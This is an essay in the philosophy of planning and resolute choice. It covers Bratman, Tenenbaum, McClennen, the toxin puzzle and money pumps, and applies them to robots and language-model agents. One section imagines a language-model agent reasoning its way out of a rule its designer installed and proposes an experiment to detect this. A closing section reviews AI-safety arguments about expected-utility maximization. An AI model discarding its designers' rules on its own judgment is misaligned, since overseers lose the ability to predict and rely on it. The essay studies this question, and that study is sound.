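Broome replies that a reason to do one of two things need not be a reason to do each of them. Suppose you have good reason to avoid being hungry this afternoon. Eating the lunch in front of you and killing yourself would both prevent hunger, but you have no reason at all to kill yourself. Similarly, a would-be murderer might have a reason to either get the poison or give up his plan, without having any reason to get the poison. Broome leaves open whether we always have reason to do what rationality requires.

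This requirement concerns an agent's intentions at one time. For intentions over time, Broome (2001), in *Are Intentions Reasons?*, proposes that an agent must either act on an intention or repudiate it, and that it needs no reason to repudiate it. The robot would then be at fault if it went off with the cable while still intending to deliver the parcel first, but not if it explicitly cancelled its plan and made a new one. This rule would be useful in a booking agent because it would stop the agent from neglecting a trip it had never cancelled. But it would do little to make the agent's plans stable, since the agent could cancel any of them at any time.

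### Whether norms for keeping plans add anything

In *Minimalism about Intention*, Tenenbaum argues that intentions for the future create no special requirements. Tenenbaum thinks the requirements on what we do and on our judgements about what to do are enough.

Tenenbaum tests this by looking for a period in which only an intention could make a difference. Suppose you think several holiday destinations are equally good and settle on Paris. A few days later, when your pay arrives, you buy a non-refundable ticket. You have no intention to keep until you settle on Paris, and once you have bought the ticket, you have an ordinary reason not to switch to London, since you would waste the fare. A special norm for keeping intentions could therefore matter only in the few days between. If you switched to London then, your holiday would be just as good, so Tenenbaum sees nothing irrational in switching.

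Tenenbaum argues that settling on a plan is useful even if no norm requires us to keep it, because intentions usually last until we act on them. A driver who knows there is a fork ahead may decide early to turn left, so that she does not have to deliberate with impatient drivers behind her. If the roads are equally good and she turns right after all, she has not made a mistake.

Tenenbaum's hardest case is Larry, who has to choose between being a professional footballer and a stay-at-home father. He can't say that either life is better or that they are equally good, and a difference of $200 would not settle the matter. Larry chooses football and spends $200 on equipment. The next day, he gives up football to become a stay-at-home father.

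Larry seems foolish because he has wasted $200. Tenenbaum replies that it would have been permissible for Larry to choose fatherhood from the start, even if it had cost $200 more. He thinks Larry seems irrational because we imagine him changing his mind over and over until he has no money left. That would be irrational, but it doesn't follow that Larry must never change his mind. Similarly, it would be disastrous to accept every drink offered at a party, but you don't have to refuse them all.

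This is a good reply about a person who changes his mind once, but it is less helpful to someone designing a robot, because the same program runs every time. If the program lets the robot switch between equally good errands for no reason, the robot may do so at every corner and never deliver anything. The designer could allow only one switch per delivery, but that would itself be a rule about keeping plans.

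Most of Tenenbaum's paper is about norms that are supposed to follow from the nature of intention or of rational agency. He leaves open whether our limits could justify a norm against reconsidering, but briefly explains why he doubts it. If you often make mistakes in arithmetic, you may do well to trust a friend's calculation, but this follows from the ordinary requirement to take suitable means to your ends, so no special norm is needed. In *Rational Powers in Action III*, Tenenbaum argues more generally that the supposed norms on intentions are either spurious or follow from instrumental reasoning about actions that take time.

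On this view, the robot's delivery of the parcel is one long action. When the gain from switching is small, the robot is right to carry on, because stopping to compare the errands would be a poor way to achieve its aims. Bratman's account supports the same conclusion, though the two philosophers disagree about whether it needs a principle of its own. On either view, the designer has to decide when the robot should stop and compare. Russell (2021) goes further in *The Myth of a State of Intending*, arguing that we need not think of intention as a mental state at all, even to explain how people coordinate their own actions over time.

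Brian Hedden defends a more general scepticism, known as time-slice rationality. He holds that what it is rational for you to do now depends only on your present mental states, and that your earlier attitudes have no more authority over you than another person's would. On this view, the robot's stored plan can still matter as evidence. If the robot made the plan after comparing all its errands, it can rely on the plan as it would on advice from another well-informed robot. But having made the plan gives the robot no further reason to keep it.

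Hedden's view fits language-model agents rather well, since each call to the model starts with a record that the model has to interpret. But a series of acceptable choices can still lead to a bad result. Larry ends up as a stay-at-home father with $200 less than if he had chosen that life at the start. If we judge each moment separately, we may find nothing to criticise. On a two-tier account, we can at least criticise Larry's habit of changing his mind, if he has one.

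### Storing a decision

Richard Holton defends not reconsidering partly on the ground that our resources for reasoning are limited. In a passage from *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009) that Tenenbaum quotes, Holton concludes that we need a way to store a decision and act on it tomorrow without reconsidering it. If we went through the reasons again tomorrow, storing the decision would not have saved us any reasoning.

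Holton also appeals to temptation. People often know that their judgement will shift when the time comes to act. Someone who has resolved to give up smoking may expect that a cigarette will seem justified after dinner, and may do better not to consider the question then. Tenenbaum says that this position "seems to stretch the limits of coherent agency". As he describes it, the agent refuses to reconsider because she might reject her plan on bad grounds, but she does not base this refusal on an ordinary judgement that she is likely to make a mistake. He admits that this description is close to a caricature.

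The objection is weaker if the smoker doesn't think about her reasons for not reconsidering. If she simply has a habit of leaving resolutions alone after dinner, she need not have any incoherent thoughts. Whether the habit is good is a separate question, as in Bratman's two-tier account.

Holton's argument from limited resources applies to the delivery robot, which also loses time when it deliberates. His argument from temptation applies only if the robot's judgement predictably worsens. A robot that scores errands by a fixed formula will not start to prefer an inferior errand just because it is nearby, unless the formula gives too much weight to distance.

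### Self-governance

Bratman later came to think that the practical benefits of planning explain why it is good to be an agent that makes plans, but not fully why the agent should follow the norms of planning in a particular case. Bratman (2016), in *The Rational Dynamics of Planning Agency*, also asks why giving special stability to plans is not "a kind of bad faith". "Bad faith" is Jean-Paul Sartre's term for the way people deceive themselves about their freedom. For example, someone who says "I have to go, I decided to" may be pretending that she has no choice.

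His answer, also in *Rational Planning Agency* (Bratman, 2017), is that the norms of planning are connected with self-governance. To govern yourself at a given time, you need plans that fit together, since otherwise it is unclear what you stand for. To govern yourself over time, you also need plans that connect what you do now with what you do later. If you have a reason to govern yourself, it can apply to this particular plan, not just to your habits.

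Bratman concludes that we should accept a modest conservatism about plans, meaning that there is some rational pressure to keep the plans we have. This pressure matters most when our other reasons do not settle what to do. Sartre described a student who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Suppose he decides to stay, and nothing relevant changes. Sartre thought a past resolution had no power over what a person does now. Bratman disagrees, so he can say that the student's earlier decision gives some rational support for staying, even though leaving would also have been reasonable at the start. There would likewise be something to be said for Larry's sticking with football.

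Tenenbaum objects to arguments of this kind in general. People care about many things besides self-governance, and it does not always come first, so it may give us a reason to keep our plans without requiring us to. Bratman replies that agents who can plan and govern themselves over time are under rational pressure to have such self-governance as an end. Even if he is right, the pressure to keep a plan is modest, and it would be odd to use it to defend a plan that had become clearly worse.

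Self-governance therefore does little to justify the robot in any of the three versions of the case, because taking the cable first was always better. It would matter more if the errands were equally good, but we would first have to show that the robot governs itself, which is doubtful if its designers chose its aims and the office staff choose its errands. Turning round also wastes time and battery power, which is a simpler reason for the robot not to switch between equally good errands.

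### Judging the act, the habit or the design

The disagreements about the robot are partly about what to judge. In the version with the hidden gain, the robot made a mistake if we judge the act, because it left 40 people waiting. It would have done 7 units better by comparing the errands, even after subtracting the 3 units for deliberation. The view that adds costs to the interim report is a view about the act.

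If we judge the habit, the robot may have done nothing wrong, because its test works well in general and the robot applied it correctly. This is the conclusion of the two-tier accounts, and Raz's emphasis on proper functioning suggests the same.

Whether the design was good depends on whether the designers could have given the robot a better test. Suppose a program could check the bookings whenever a request arrived from a meeting room, losing 0.05 units each time. If one request in 100 hid a gain like this one, and the check never raised a false alarm, it would bring in 0.07 units per request on average. The designers should then have included the check, even if the existing test was good enough to make the robot's habit reasonable.

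Someone could accept that the robot did the worse thing, that it did so by following a good habit, and that its designers could have given it a better one. A two-tier account has more trouble when the gain from changing the plan is obvious, because the same agent may then have to defend both its habit and its act. Bratman says that Smart's objection is a problem for theories about reflective agents, who try to justify both the rules they accept and what they do. An ordinary delivery robot is not reflective in this way, because it only applies a rule that its designers justify. A language-model agent may be an intermediate case, because it can read its instructions about when to reconsider and assess whether they make sense in the case at hand.

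## Carrying out a plan against present preference

In most of the cases so far, something had changed since the agent made its plan, such as the price of a ticket. The hardest case is when everything happens as the agent expected, but it still prefers to depart from its plan when the time comes. The effort of reconsidering can't justify keeping the plan, because the agent already knows that it would gain by departing from it.

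### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines that an eccentric billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The billionaire will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check whether you have that intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money, which will be in your account hours before you are due to drink it.

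Suppose the money is worth 100 units to you and the illness −5. The possible outcomes form a tree with two stages:

- At midnight, you intend to drink the toxin, and the money arrives in the morning.
  - In the afternoon, you drink it: 95.
  - In the afternoon, you don't drink it: 100.
- At midnight, you don't intend to drink the toxin, and no money arrives.
  - In the afternoon, you drink it: −5.
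  - In the afternoon, you don't drink it: 0.

On either branch, you do 5 units better by not drinking. You know this at midnight, which makes it hard to intend to drink. You can't solve this by planning to form the intention and then change your mind, because someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink. The billionaire's contract rules out arrangements that would give you a reason to drink, such as signing an agreement to donate everything you own to your least favourite political party if you don't. It also rules out hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the facts.

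Kavka concludes that we can't intend whatever we want to intend, any more than we can believe whatever we want to believe. Intentions depend on reasons for the intended act. The million dollars is an excellent reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

McClennen (1993), in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, compares three ways of making choices over time. A naive chooser (McClennen's word is "myopic") adopts the plan with the best result without asking whether it will follow through. A sophisticated chooser predicts what it will want later and adopts only plans it expects to carry out. A resolute chooser adopts a plan for its result and, provided events turn out as expected, carries it out even if it would choose differently when deciding afresh.

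In an earlier book, McClennen made the billionaire's test stricter. As Bratman describes this version, the machine also checks whether you have the capacity to act on your intention, which you lack if you will later reconsider and abandon it. The choosers then do as follows:

| | Kavka's test | McClennen's test |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 100 | 0 |
| Sophisticated | 0 | 0 |
| Resolute | 95 | 95 |

The naive chooser can do best on Kavka's terms. Nobody can plan to get the money without drinking, which would be worth 100, because planning not to drink excludes intending to drink. The best plan available is therefore to drink and get 95. The naive chooser sincerely adopts this plan and collects the money, but in the afternoon it prefers not to be ill and doesn't drink. McClennen's test detects in advance that it won't drink, so under that test the naive chooser gets nothing. The sophisticated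 chooser predicts that it won't drink, so it can't form the intention and fails both tests. The resolute chooser forms the intention, gets the money and drinks the toxin.

### McClennen's argument for resoluteness

McClennen thinks resolute choosers do better by their own standards. Suppose someone sets aside £500 in January for a holiday in December, but correctly predicts that in June she will want to spend the money on a phone. She could pay £20 to lock the money away until December, which would leave £480 for the holiday. These are her preferences at each time, from best to worst:

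| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Best | £500 holiday | phone |
| Middle | £480 holiday | £500 holiday |
| Worst | phone | £480 holiday |

If she is naive, she leaves the money alone and buys the phone in June. If she is sophisticated, she foresees this and pays the £20. If she is resolute, she leaves the money alone and has a £500 holiday. She prefers the £500 holiday to the £480 one in both January and June, so the resolute chooser does better than the sophisticated chooser by her own standards at both times. The resolute chooser can also still use the money in an emergency.

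The argument challenges separability, the principle that an agent partway through a plan must choose as it would if it faced the remaining options afresh. A sophisticated chooser accepts separability and pays £20 because of it. Only her disposition to choose afresh in June prevents her from having the £500 holiday, so McClennen thinks she has a reason to change that disposition. Decision theorists already recommend sophisticated choice over naive choice because it gives better results, and McClennen recommends resolute choice over sophisticated choice for the same reason.

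McClennen allows a resolute chooser to abandon a plan when it learns something new about the outcomes. He also considers the case for resoluteness weaker for agents with reason to doubt their own capacity for rational choice, and he limits his argument to certain kinds of problem.

*The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990) describes critics who object that resolute plans are impossible to carry out. In their view, agents can make resolutions but will always choose as if they had made no resolution, like naive choosers. This may be true of some people, but it is much less convincing about machines, because a programmer can write a program that stores a plan and carries it out without comparing the options again. The remaining question is whether such an agent would be rational.

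### What speaks for drinking in the afternoon

Bratman thinks a reasonable person would not drink the toxin. By the afternoon, the money is either in your account or not, and nothing you do will change that. If you deliberate then, the only thing left to decide is whether to spend the afternoon in pain.

McClennen argued that Bratman's own theory supports drinking the toxin. Bratman defends habits of not reconsidering partly because they help people coordinate with their later selves, and the toxin puzzle looks like such a problem, since you benefit tonight from being someone who will drink tomorrow. Bratman agrees that habits can bring such benefits, but his theory makes an exception when an agent would obviously gain by changing its plan. In the afternoon, you would obviously gain by not drinking.

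McClennen and Bratman compare drinking with different alternatives. McClennen compares the resolute chooser's 95 units with the sophisticated chooser's 0, while Bratman compares the 95 with the 100 you could have by leaving the vial alone. Under McClennen's test, nobody at midnight can count on getting 100, and by the afternoon nobody who has the money can still end up with 0. Each comparison is correct for its own time, and the dispute is about whether the midnight comparison can still justify drinking in the afternoon. It is hard to see how it could if drinking no longer brings about any of the benefit.

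The saver may have a better reason to keep her plan than the person with the vial. Bratman later proposed a test based on regret. Roughly, an agent has reason to resist temptation if it would later be glad to have kept its plan and would regret having abandoned it. The saver may well be glad in December that she did not buy the phone. Someone who has drunk the toxin has the same million dollars as before and is also ill. The test therefore supports some resolute choices without supporting McClennen's answer to the toxin puzzle.

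### Bratman's conjecture about machines

Bratman reaches a different conclusion about artificial agents. In his 1992 article, he conjectures that the fifth of his six views, the two-tier account without an exception for obvious gains, may be right for designing a machine. His argument for this unrestricted view has these steps:

1. Smart's charge of rule-worship applies to a reflective agent, which tries to justify both its rules and its acts.
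2. A designer only has to choose a general strategy for the machine, and can choose it entirely for its long-run results.
3. The designer therefore never has to use consequences to justify the strategy and then refuse to consider them in a particular case.
4. So the designer can build in whichever strategy works well enough, even if it sometimes makes the machine keep a plan when it would obviously gain by changing it.

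Bratman allows that the best strategy might include an exception for obvious gains, but on the unrestricted view, whether it does depends on the results. He also allows that resolute choice might be the best strategy for some situations.

An offer like the billionaire's is less far-fetched for a machine than for a person, since someone could read the machine's code or run a copy to see what it will do. Suppose a machine receives one such offer a year, worth 95 units if it will keep its plan and 0 otherwise. It also has ten ordinary plans a year that it could obviously improve by 4 units each. A designer could choose among these rules:

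| Rule | From the offer | From ordinary plans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change any plan when the gain is obvious | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Never change a plan | 95 | 0 | 95 |
| Keep a plan if its benefit depended on being certain to keep it; otherwise change it when the gain is obvious | 95 | 40 | 135 |

The last rule is the best of the three and is close to what McClennen recommends. Bratman's argument lets the designer install the rule without settling whether a reflective person ought to drink the toxin.

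### The reply from DeHelian and McClennen

DeHelian and McClennen replied that people and machines do not need different standards. With the help of McClennen's other writings, one can set out their argument like this:

1. McClennen's book does not defend the unrestricted view. In its version of resolute choice, a plan governs later choices only if the agent can defend it both when it makes the plan and when it acts. *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, a chapter by the philosopher Adrian Piper, describes the position in the same way.
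2. An agent can defend a plan at both times if planning in this way saves resources that it values at both times, as in the case of the £20 fee.
3. The agent can then see a point in keeping its plan, so it is less open to the charge of following a rule blindly. In this respect, the view does as well as Bratman's restricted account.
4. Nothing central to Bratman's theory of plans prevents him from accepting this view.
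5. Since a reflective agent could accept it too, there is no need for a separate standard for artificial intelligence.

The second step is the most doubtful. In the afternoon, you can be glad that you are someone who keeps such plans, since this is why you are rich, but you would be just as rich if you poured the toxin away. You can defend the policy at both times without being able to defend drinking the toxin, so the conflict that worried Bratman returns. DeHelian and McClennen claim only to reduce that conflict. They are probably right, because their condition excludes plans that never benefited the later self.

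George Smith, who commented on Bratman's article, also rejects the contrast between people and machines. *Strategies, scheduling effects, and the stability of intentions* (1992) argues that plans are stable partly because any real reasoner has to schedule its thinking. For example, a program that reviews its plans every ten minutes keeps each plan until the next review, whatever its principles for revising plans. Smith adds that people cannot override all the rules that govern their reasoning by reflecting on them either, so the capacity to reflect does not separate people from machines. These arguments weaken the contrast but do not settle the toxin puzzle, because the agent in that puzzle has all morning to think.

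### A machine that can question its rule

Bratman's article does not discuss a machine that can reason about the rule its designer gave it, as a language-model agent can. Such an agent is reflective in Bratman's sense if it looks for a justification both for a rule like "never change a booking once the client has approved it" and for following that rule on a particular occasion. The following extends his argument to such agents.

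If the designer puts the rule in ordinary code outside the language model, that code blocks any change to the booking, regardless of how the model evaluates the rule. The designer can still choose the rule for its long-run results, so this doesn't refute the conjecture. But the agent then keeps its plan much as Ulysses kept to his course, and it can't make an exception that the designer did not foresee.

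If the rule is only an instruction or a habit from training, the agent may argue itself out of it. Suppose the designer installs the best rule in the table and expects 135 units a year. In the afternoon, the agent reasons as Bratman does and concludes that drinking is pointless. Anyone who tests a copy of the agent can discover this in advance, so the billionaire doesn't pay, and the total falls to 40. The designer wrongly assumed that the agent would follow the rule.

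The conjecture must therefore also assume that agents of this kind will keep following the rule after examining it. This gives a designer a practical reason to want what DeHelian and McClennen describe, a plan the agent can defend both when making it and when acting on it. The reason holds even if Bratman is right about what is rational, because an agent may get better results from a slightly worse rule that it keeps than from a better one that it abandons.

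A researcher could test how much this matters by giving a language-model agent a benefit up front for agreeing to do a tedious job later. Only some copies of the agent would have time to reason just before the job. If those copies back out more often than the rest, the designer cannot rely on the instruction alone.

### A money pump

McClennen's saver loses £20 because her preferences change between January and June. An agent can also lose money with preferences that stay the same. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives the example of an academic choosing among three job contracts in 1955:

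- Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000.
- Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500.
- Contract C is an assistant professorship at $6,000.

The academic prefers C to A because it pays a lot more. She prefers B to C because it has more prestige for slightly less money, and A to B for the same reason, so her preferences form a cycle. She starts with A, and the dean lets her swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, charging $20 for each swap. She now has the contract she started with and is $60 poorer. A series of trades like this, which leaves an agent worse off by its own preferences, is called a money pump.

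She could avoid the loss in this version by thinking ahead. She would accept the third swap if she got that far, so the second swap would lead her back to A at a loss. She should therefore accept the first swap, refuse the second and stay with C.

Gustafsson describes another version that catches agents who think ahead. In terms of the same contracts, the dean makes up to three offers, and accepting any of them ends the process:

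1. Pay $20 and keep the full professorship.
2. Take the associate professorship for free.
3. Take the assistant professorship for free.

If she refuses all three, she keeps the full professorship and pays nothing. But a sophisticated chooser reasons backwards. At the third offer, she would take the assistant professorship, because she prefers it to the full one. At the second, she is therefore in effect choosing between the associate and the assistant professorship, and she would take the associate one. At the first, she is in effect choosing between the associate professorship and the full one less $20. She prefers the full one even after paying, so she pays $20 to keep a professorship she could have kept for nothing. Gustafsson shows that a longer version can make such an agent pay more than $1 million, if small increases in money do not break the cycle in its preferences.

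A resolute chooser plans at the start to refuse every offer and then does so, keeping the full professorship for free. Only the last refusal goes against her preferences, since at that point she would rather be an assistant professor. McClennen holds in *Formalizing a pragmatic perspective* that agents who violate the usual axioms of rational preference do not always suffer such losses, though naive ones typically can.

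### Whether resoluteness is a real escape

Gustafsson argues that resolute choice, however one understands it, does not rescue preferences like these. He thinks the academic acts irrationally if she refuses the last offer while still preferring the assistant professorship all things considered. Her plan served her ends when she adopted it but no longer does. This is essentially Bratman's point about the afternoon.

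She might instead change her preferences when she adopts the plan, so that she no longer wants the other contracts. Gustafsson replies that if she has to replace her preferences to avoid losing money, this supports the claim that something was wrong with them. Alternatively, adopting the plan might make her unable to accept the last offer. But the original problem did not include the option of binding herself in advance, and if it had, the dean could have made that option expensive.

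Finally, she might come to value sticking to the plan for its own sake. Gustafsson asks why she would care about this at the last offer, since her reasons for adopting the plan no longer apply. Like the critics of bootstrapping, he denies that merely deciding to do something gives anyone a reason to do it.

These objections challenge the rationality of resolute agents, but someone might still build one. A program that stores "refuse all three offers" and follows it will keep its $20 even if following the plan is irrational. The possibility of such agents matters when people use money pumps to predict what advanced AI will be like.

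### The pressure to maximize expected utility

The prediction is that sufficiently advanced AI agents will behave as if they maximize expected utility. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, reconstructs the argument from four axioms about preferences:

- Completeness: for any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
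- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, but not when the chance of C is high enough.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B when the rest of the gamble is the same.

Mathematicians have proved that an agent satisfying all four axioms behaves as if it maximizes expected utility. The argument also includes the claims that anyone can exploit an agent that violates an axiom and that advanced AI will not be exploitable in this way.

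Bales rejects both additions. Nobody has found a money pump for continuity. The closest case is an agent that will pay a penny to reduce the risk of some terrible outcome, however unlikely, but that agent has not suffered a guaranteed loss. Bales also doubts that developers will eliminate every exploitable preference. To exploit a preference, someone has to know about it and be able to take advantage of it, and an agent with perfectly ordered preferences can still fall for a fraud. Removing every flaw would also take effort and computation that developers could use for something else. Company boards, for example, often decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences, yet competition has not forced them to stop.

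Elliott Thornley makes a different objection in *There are no coherence theorems*. Money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they rely on substantive assumptions that may be false of artificial agents. Philosophers usually conclude from these arguments that agents are rationally required to satisfy some axiom, whereas people in AI safety conclude that advanced agents will satisfy it. Critics replied online that the trades in a money pump, combined with a standard theorem, give the kind of result Thornley says does not exist. The answer was that a simple money pump rules out only circular preferences, while maximizing expected utility requires more. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but has no preference between A and C, violates transitivity even though its preferences are not circular.

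Remembering past choices can protect an agent with incomplete preferences. Larry could not rank football against fatherhood, and he lost $200 by turning down fatherhood for football and then switching back. Thornley has proposed a rule that prevents this by forbidding an agent to choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule Larry would stay with football, because fatherhood less $200 is worse than the fatherhood he turned down.

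This rule violates separability, since what Larry may choose depends on what he refused earlier. But it never makes him act against his preferences, because he does not prefer fatherhood minus $200 to football, so Gustafsson's objection to acting against one's preferences does not apply. Gustafsson would still reject the rule because he accepts separability. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds for his purpose of modelling AI behaviour, so the matter remains open.

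Resoluteness weakens the pressure on AI agents to maximize expected utility but does not remove it, because resoluteness protects an agent only if it has a plan that covers the offers it receives. If the dean's offers surprise an academic with circular preferences, she may lose her $60 before she thinks of making a plan. Bales still accepts the more modest claim that the threat of exploitation will push advanced agents towards maximizing expected utility, especially in situations they often meet.

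Even the stronger claim would do little to help us predict what an agent will do because, as Bales points out, we can describe any behaviour as maximizing expected utility. The academic who refuses the last offer behaves as if she values "a full professorship that I planned to keep" more than an assistant professorship. This description is accurate, but nobody could use it to predict her refusal without knowing about her plan.

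### Predicting a resolute agent

A sophisticated agent, like any continuous optimizer, is predictable from its present preferences, beliefs and remaining options. A copy with the same ones but a different history would make the same choice, apart from ties and random variation.

Two resolute agents with the same preferences may choose differently if only one of them has made a plan. Suppose both have a million dollars and a vial of toxin, and both would rather not be ill. One planned to drink the toxin as part of the billionaire's deal, and the other found the vial on a shelf. Only the first will drink it. An observer who knew all their preferences but not their plans would wrongly predict that neither will drink.

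The observer also has to know whether the first agent still has the plan, since that agent may drop it after learning, for example, that the toxin is more dangerous than the billionaire said.

An observer who knows a resolute agent's plan needs to know less about the agent's changing preferences. If the saver is resolute, her travel agent can expect her to pay for the holiday in December without knowing how much she wanted a phone in June. If she is naive, she may describe the same plan just as sincerely in January, but the travel agent will lose the booking. To predict what an agent will do from a written plan, an observer therefore also needs evidence that the agent keeps its plans when it would rather not, such as its record on similar occasions.
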